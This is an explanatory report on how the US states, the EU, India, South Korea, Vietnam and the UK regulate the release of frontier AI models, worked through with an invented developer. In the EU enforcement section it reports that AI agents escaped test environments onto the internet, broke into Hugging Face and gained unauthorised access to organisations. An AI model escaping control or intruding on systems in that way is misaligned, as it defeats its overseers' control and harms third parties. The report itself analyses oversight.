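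The developer would have made that judgement itself. The bill created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development, but companies would not have needed its approval to release a model. The Attorney General could have taken a reckless developer to court. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the required safeguards mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

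Governor Gavin Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave several reasons for rejecting the bill:

- A law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- The bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.
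- Rules should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do, and they should keep pace with the technology.

Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

His first reason is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, since that law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His second reason would make sense for a regulator like the FDA, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever its developer sells it for. The two bills differ more in what they require.

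### SB 53: publish a framework and follow it

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. A State Assembly committee analysis calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

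A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website and comply with it. Among other things, the framework describes how the company:

- sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests for them
- chooses safeguards on the basis of those tests
- reviews the tests and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
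- uses outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- protects unreleased weights from theft

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition would probably not cover a person using a model's code to break into a network, although that kind of danger prompted the federal action against Fable 5.

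The requirement most closely tied to a release is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It can publish all of this in a system card, and it can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

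"Deploy" means giving any third party access to use, modify or copy the model. Giving selected partners early access therefore counts as deployment, unless they are mainly helping to develop or evaluate the model. A developer that uses a model only internally does not have to publish a report, but a large developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

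The invented company's chatbot, API, triage tool and downloadable weights would all count as deployments of the same model. The company could publish its report and the weights at the same time, because no official has to read the report first.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its risks, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about nine hours of revenue for the invented company. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause refers only to large developers. SB 53 does not give the Attorney General a way to stop a release, but it leaves remedies under other laws intact, and the Attorney General might try to use those.

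Outsiders will have little official information about compliance. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on incidents, and the state's Attorney General on employee disclosures. Both reports will contain only anonymous totals, and neither has to show whether developers followed their frameworks. So the public may learn of a breach only if the Attorney General sues or an employee speaks out. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until they take effect on 1 January 2027.

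### How New York lost its ban

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a rule much like the one in SB 1047. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The ban would also have applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation.

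The developer would again have been the first to assess the risk. But the Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. The Attorney General could also have sought an injunction, which could have stopped the release of a dangerous model if the Attorney General had learned of it in time and persuaded a judge.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection had merit, because the Act did not define how much risk was unreasonable, and a developer might have learned where the limit lay only in court. But the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026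 removed the unreasonable-risk standard instead of making it more specific.

New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) replaces the 2025 text with one that closely follows SB 53. It removes the ban and the injunctions, and "deploy" no longer includes internal use. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill is slightly stricter than SB 53 about frameworks, which must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting and publication requirements.

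The new text also creates the state's register of developers. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Although this wording resembles a licence requirement, the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the section gives the office no grounds for refusing a complete one. A developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, far less than delaying a major model would cost.

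### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the main addition is a requirement for large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Carahsoft's summary for government buyers, *IL AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), adds that developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency.

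Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the audit as part of a wider move away from relying on developers' self-reporting. Before the Illinois bill, a New York State Senate draft of the RAISE Act included a yearly independent audit, but the version that passed did not.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
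| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency report for a new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to refuse a release | None | None | None |

All three laws also require developers to report serious incidents, within periods that range from 24 hours to 15 days.

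An auditor with access to internal records is much more likely to find a breach than an official who reads the developer's website. But a yearly audit may come months after a release, and a compliance audit does not determine whether the model was safe enough to release.

### Can disclosure work like approval?

A published framework can bind a company more tightly than a voluntary promise. If the company writes in its framework that it will not release a model above a certain level of danger without certain safeguards, releasing such a model without them breaks the law. The company has in effect written its own licensing rule, which the state can enforce with penalties.

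How much this protects the public depends on what the company writes. Suppose two developers have equally capable models that each complete 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and each developer's safeguards block 90% of harmful requests.

| | What the framework promises | If the developer releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | No release of a model that completes more than 20% of the tasks unless safeguards block 95% of harmful requests | It breaks its framework |
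| Developer B | Managers will consider the test results and take appropriate measures | It probably keeps to its framework |

The two releases are equally dangerous, but only Developer A risks a penalty. An auditor checking compliance might find nothing wrong at Developer B. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that making precise promises increases its legal risk.

Developer A could also change its framework. California and New York require a developer to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Neither law requires the developer to wait before relying on the new version. Developer A could apparently lower its 95% to 85% the day before launch and explain the change a few weeks later.

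Other pressures push companies toward stronger frameworks. Developer B's sentence might be too vague to count as a description of its thresholds, particularly in New York. Customers and journalists can compare rival companies' frameworks. A developer that exaggerates its safeguards commits a separate violation, and California protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation. Disclosure can therefore restrain a company that is tempted to break specific promises, but it does much less to restrain one that openly sets itself a low standard.

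Some legislators want to close this gap. New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), a bill from May, would require the state's new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), from the same senator, would require yearly outside verification. The verifier would also identify any parts of a framework that are too unclear to check, and the developer could not make the verifier's payment depend on the result. From 2029, verifiers would need state accreditation. Both bills went to a committee.

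In California, an early version of AB 1405 from 2025 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. An early version of SB 813 from the same year would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have released models without certification, but having it would have given them a defence in some lawsuits.

The most detailed proposal is federal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, and would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an organisation licensed by the department to assess whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. The invented company, with revenue of about $3 billion over that time, would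 not need this assessment.

### The federal effort to displace state laws

The FRONTIER Act would also limit what states can do. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law, but it has not yet done so for frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

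President Trump then tried to pressure the states without an act of Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. The order does not itself cancel any state law, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to do so.

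That pressure may work even without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a broader law than the three on frontier models. Colorado replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices, before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports, though the letter may not have been the only reason.

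Congress has meanwhile moved toward narrower pre-emption. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed pre-empting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan followed with the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

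On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different approach, in which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would remain in force. She has not released the full text. The minimum would be simple to apply to penalties, since $3 million is more than $1 million. It would be harder to apply if one law required stricter audits and the other required stricter frameworks, because someone would have to decide which law protects people more.

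The two sides still disagreed at a debate in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wanted one national standard, while Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and he plans to reintroduce his Utah bill.

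Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

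## What must a developer do before releasing a model in the European Union?

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. The maker of a high-risk system, such as a tool for hiring or medical triage, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The developer of a powerful general-purpose model must test it, reduce its risks and report to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to get a model restricted or withdrawn.

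The Act also bans some kinds of AI. Since 2 December 2026, these have included systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and violators can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### High-risk systems: the steps before sale

Like the FDA, the EU classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose. A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be, or be part of, a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as a lift or most medical software. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and border control.

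The maker has to complete these steps:

1. It decides whether the system is high-risk. A system with a listed purpose can escape the label if it only does a minor task, such as sorting job applications into folders, but the maker must record its reasons. This exception does not apply if the system profiles people.
2. It sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring after sale.
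3. It writes a technical file on the system's design, data, test results, human oversight and known limits, and keeps it for ten years.
4. It completes the conformity assessment, or has an outside body do so.
5. It signs a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, and so takes legal responsibility for that claim.
6. It puts the CE mark on the system, the same mark that appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe.
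7. If the system's purpose is in Annex III, it enters the system in an EU database. Systems for critical infrastructure go in national registers.

How much protection this gives depends largely on who carries out step 4:

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The maker, if it fully applies official EU standards, otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
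| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need an outside check | The outside body that checks the product | 2 August 2028 |

The outside bodies, called notified bodies, are testing organisations approved by a national authority. If one finds a system inadequate, it can refuse the certificate, and the maker then can't legally sell the system. If the police or immigration authorities plan to use a biometric system that needs an outside check, a public supervisory authority does the check instead. This is approval before release in the strict sense, but it covers only a small group of systems. The maker of a hiring tool can write the file, assess it and start selling the tool without any outside review. National authorities can demand the file later and order the tool off the market.

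The invented company's triage tool would face a stricter check. Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients, which alone makes the tool high-risk. It is probably also a medical device that needs a notified body's certificate, which EU medical device law already requires.

A maker that substantially changes a high-risk system has to repeat the assessment, unless it planned and documented the changes in the first one. The FDA has a similar arrangement for updates.

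### The 2026 delay

The two dates in the table were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, partly because the technical standards that makers were supposed to follow were not ready. Makers of biometric systems especially need those standards, because they can't assess their own products without them.

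*MARLA* (2026), a proposal for how regulators can learn from applying the Act, points out that most of the formal evidence from conformity assessments would come from the high-risk duties, and that this evidence does not yet exist in mature form. So it is too early to say whether the assessments catch dangerous faults or how often notified bodies refuse a certificate.

### General-purpose models: notification and testing

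The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, as scheduled, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Every developer must keep technical documentation, give information about its model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before offering a model, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

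Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to the law firm Steptoe, a model can get this status in two ways. The Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts.

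A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to *Article 52*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act. The invented company's 25,000 chips would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under five days. The company would know this before training began, so its notification could be due months before it had a model to release. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation. It can keep training without waiting for an answer, because the notification is not an application.

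Once a model has systemic-risk status, the developer must:

- evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack
- report serious incidents to the authorities

These duties also apply if the developer gives the weights away. The EU exempts some open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk, as the news site Arab 48 explains in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The invented company must fulfill these duties whichever of its four products it launches first. Its chatbot must also tell users that they are talking to a machine.

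### The model report

The Act gives little detail on how to evaluate a model or when its risks are low enough. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, from July 2025, provides more. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its chapter on safety and security, which is for developers of models with systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each. It then assesses every new model against the framework. The process covers four main dangers: loss of human control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to CSET, a company must complete the process before releasing a new model in the EU or significantly updating an old one. CSET considers the process much more demanding than common industry practice.

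The company then sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. It must generally do so before placing the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The report describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and the company's reasons for going ahead, and includes any reports from external evaluators.

The Code allows several exceptions:

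- The full report may arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report with its reasons for the release.
- The company may leave out information that national security law forbids it to share.
- It can do without external evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find qualified ones.

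If the invented company launched on Thursday 1 October 2026 under the first exception, its full report would be due on 22 October, when people could already have been downloading the weights for three weeks. Even if the company submits the report on time, it does not have to wait for anyone to read it before launching.

The Code contains something like the bans that California and New York dropped. A signatory promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, but it writes the criteria itself. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the AI Office depends on developers' own definitions, which are hard to compare, and that nobody makes developers account for choices such as when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public classification of these choices. The AI Office is still better placed than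 a reader of a Californian framework, because it receives the reasoning behind each release and can question it.

Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that refuses to sign must still show that it meets the same duties under the Act in another way.

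### Can the Commission stop a release?

The Commission can't stop a release by withholding approval, because no approval exists to withhold. It can act against a model afterwards, with powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, groups them under four articles of the Act:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
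| 92 | Evaluate the model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply, reduce risks, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API or even to source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. With this access, it could test the model's hacking skills itself.

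Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can "request" that a developer take a measure, and under Article 101 it can fine a developer that refuses. It can also fine a developer for giving a misleading answer or blocking access to a model. The maximum fine for the invented company would be about $30 million, or 30 times California's maximum for a single violation. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises from those talks binding.

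It is unclear whether the Commission could use Article 93 before a launch. The Commission learns about a large model early through the notification, and Article 93 lets it ask a developer to restrict "the making available on the market" without expressly requiring that sales have begun. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service, so a company with nothing on sale might argue that it isn't a provider yet. The Commission has not announced any attempt to use the power this way. The question matters most for models with published weights, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

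### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks.

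In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in a test had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the companies to fix their problems and mentioned the power to recall models. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen.

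Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent the requests in October because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. On 6 November, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

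The Commission received the answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. The Commission has not fined anyone or restricted a model under these powers.

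A formal case would probably depend on whether the Act covers a model that causes harm during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about this. The companies can point to the Act's exemption for research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to address risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Its argument is stronger for a model that Europeans can already buy than for an unreleased prototype. If the companies win, EU law will have a gap for internal models, as several American laws do.

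Critics also worry about how much the AI Office can verify. In an open letter to EU leaders, several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside developers' laboratories.

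### Do these rules keep AI out of Europe?

Some AI products reach Europe late or not at all, and companies often blame regulation. The best evidence comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Developers delayed or withheld at least 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States (Euronews, 2026). Meta had the highest rate, at 26%. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of 68 cases, and nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

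The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, accounted for most of the regulatory delays, rather than the AI Act, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. The UK figure fits this, because the UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has no AI Act. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to tougher enforcement of data protection law and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

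Two delays in Europe came before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Claude 3 Opus reached EU users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late, in May 2024. In June 2024, Meta held back its AI products in Europe after the Irish data protection authority objected to its use of Facebook and Instagram posts for training (Taylor Wessing, 2024).

Apple's new version of its Siri assistant, released in September 2026, is a more recent test. Apple offers it to EU users on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads. If the AI Act were the obstacle, it should affect the Mac too. According to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*, Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to open its phones and tablets to rival services. A spokesperson told Reuters that the decision was Apple's alone. Both accounts may be accurate, since the law allows the assistant on conditions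 that Apple does not want to accept.

The cause is harder to isolate for other products. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots had also largely not launched in the EU by October, and Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) points to a combination of EU rules on data protection, interoperability and AI. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the burden of these rules. According to CEPA, a policy institute, many European policymakers suspect them of delaying products to make a political point, though the companies say they are only being careful.

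GovAI's finding about the AI Act is limited because the data include only ten months in which the rules for general-purpose models applied, and none in which the Commission could enforce them. Developers risked little by ignoring those rules in 2025, but they now risk a fine of 3% of their turnover. If enforcement starts to delay releases, the gap between the EU and the UK should widen for models launched after August 2026.

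## What have India, South Korea, Vietnam and the United Kingdom tried?

None of these four countries now requires government approval before a company releases a frontier model. India asked companies to get approval in 2024 but dropped the request two weeks later. South Korea and Vietnam have passed broad AI laws that are only beginning to take effect. The United Kingdom tests some of the world's most advanced models before release, but only if the developers agree.

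### India: two weeks of asking for permission

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory. It told them to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering Indian users any AI model that was "under-testing / unreliable", as quoted by NDTV. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible. *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), a client note from the law firm JSA, links the advisory to the government's anger over an answer Google's Gemini chatbot gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

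The advisory did not define "unreliable". Every language model sometimes gives false answers, so on a literal reading the rule covered all of them. The advisory also set no test for models to pass and no deadline for a decision. Start-up founders protested, and the minister responsible replied within days that only large platforms needed permission, although the text did not exempt smaller ones. Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling* quotes an official who advised platforms to seek consent from consumers, which is different from government permission.

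The advisory's legal force was doubtful. It relied on the Information Technology Act of 2000 and rules from 2021, which set duties for platforms that carry other people's content. Neither requires a permit to launch a model, and a ministry can't create a licensing system by letter. But platforms had reason to be careful. The ministry warned of penalties for breaking the Act or the rules, and a platform that breaks the rules can lose its legal protection for what users post.

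On 15 March the ministry issued a new version because of ambiguities in the first, according to JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024). The new version no longer asked companies to seek permission, but it still asked for labels. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, sees the withdrawal as evidence of an agile government. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, had called the original a "rushed foray" into regulation, and both descriptions may be fair.

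India has since moved away from approval. The governance guidelines the ministry published in November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and propose a national database of AI incidents.

### South Korea: duties without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers high-impact, high-performance and generative AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Officials called its safety duties for high-performance AI a world first, although similar duties already applied in the EU and California.

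The Act's implementing decree sets the threshold for high-performance AI at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the same as California's, and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. The developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for safety incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but it does not have to wait for the ministry's agreement. The invented company's model used twice the threshold, so it would probably be covered.

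The Act defines high-impact AI by its use in areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. Before launch, a company must check whether its product is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry to confirm. If the product is high-impact, the company must manage its risks, arrange human supervision, keep records and be able to explain the system's results as far as technically possible. The Act encourages companies to have these products certified before launch but does not require it. The hospital triage tool would probably count as high-impact.

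The ministry can order a company to correct or stop a violation. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists disobeying such an order and refusing an inspection among the offences that can lead to a fine. The maximum fine is 30 million won (Park, 2026), or about $20,000, which the invented company earns in roughly ten minutes.

The government promised a grace period of at least one year for both these fines and fact-finding investigations, according to Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. The ministry had earlier rejected calls to suspend the law's duties, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. Companies must therefore obey the law, but until at least January 2027 officials will largely not investigate whether they do. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be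 all roar, no bite*, written before the law took effect, quotes ministry documents that describe the effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

South Korea is more lenient than the EU mainly in its penalties. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) exaggerates the difference when it contrasts South Korea's "minimal enforcement" with extensive government evaluations before launch in the EU. The makers of most high-risk systems in the EU will assess their own products.

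### Vietnam: checks for 46 uses

Vietnam’s National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has been in force since 1 March 2026. It divides AI systems into three classes, and the provider decides which one its system belongs to:

| Class | Which systems | What the provider must do before use |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Those that could seriously damage life, health, rights, public interests or national security | Classify the system, notify the science ministry and complete a conformity assessment |
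| Medium risk | Those that could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI | Classify the system and notify the ministry |
| Low risk | All others | Classify the system |

Under Article 13, a high-risk system may be used only after a conformity assessment. Providers can usually assess the system themselves or hire a registered body to do it, but some systems need a certificate from one.

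The Vietnamese Prime Minister's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which took effect on 15 August, lists 46 systems, 31 of them in transport, and defines each by its use. Only a few need outside certification. These include four systems that make or carry out decisions about ethnic and religious affairs, for example by stopping someone's benefits because of suspected fraud. They also include large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases. The maker of an autonomous flight control system can assess its own product under this law, although aviation rules may require other checks.

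The list mostly covers systems that act without a person's approval. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* explains that the rules generally exclude a system from it if someone independently reviews the system's decisions before they take effect. A bank could therefore keep a lending tool off the list by having a credit officer approve each loan. This protects customers if the officer examines each application, but much less if the officer approves hundreds a day without reading them.

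Vietnam's implementing decree classifies systems and covers a model only as a component of one, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*. A frontier model is therefore not high-risk just because it is powerful. The invented company could apparently publish its weights without notifying anyone. Its chatbot might be medium-risk, in which case the company would have to notify the ministry before launch but would not need a reply. The triage tool is not on the list, because the two healthcare entries cover only robots and similar machines that treat patients.

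Vietnam has hardly applied the high-risk rules yet. Listed systems in use before 15 August have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Listed systems launched in the six months after 15 August also have until 1 March 2027. A company could therefore launch one in December 2026 and finish its assessment afterwards, although the law describes the assessment as a condition of use. Authorities can suspend a system during this period if it could cause serious damage.

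The law leaves penalties to later rules, and the main implementing decree contains no schedule of fines, according to *Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP AI Law Compliance*, by the compliance software company AesirX. Companies may worry more about compensation. Legal 500's *Who Pays When An AI System Causes Harm Despite Compliance?* (2026) points out that a business using a high-risk system must generally compensate anyone it harms, even if the business passed the assessment and followed every other rule.

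### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). In February 2024 the institute reported that it had begun testing advanced models before release. Developers can refuse any request it makes.

Developers have sometimes given the institute much more access than a customer would get. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes "deep system access" at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The companies let testers examine unreleased versions of their safeguards, for example. OpenAI said the institute sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards after testers found ways around them.

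*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. The developer decides what to do about each one, and can release a model even if the institute considers it too dangerous.

Outsiders can't make a full list of the models the institute did not test. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it their latest models before release, as Google had done with Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

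The best-known case of a model missing the institute's tests before release is Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which approved partners received on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes it as the first Anthropic model to do so. In a letter quoted by The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute explained that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September.

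Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision on Mythos 5.1. Later in September, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US officials had reviewed them. That request may explain the decision, but the reports relied on unnamed sources.

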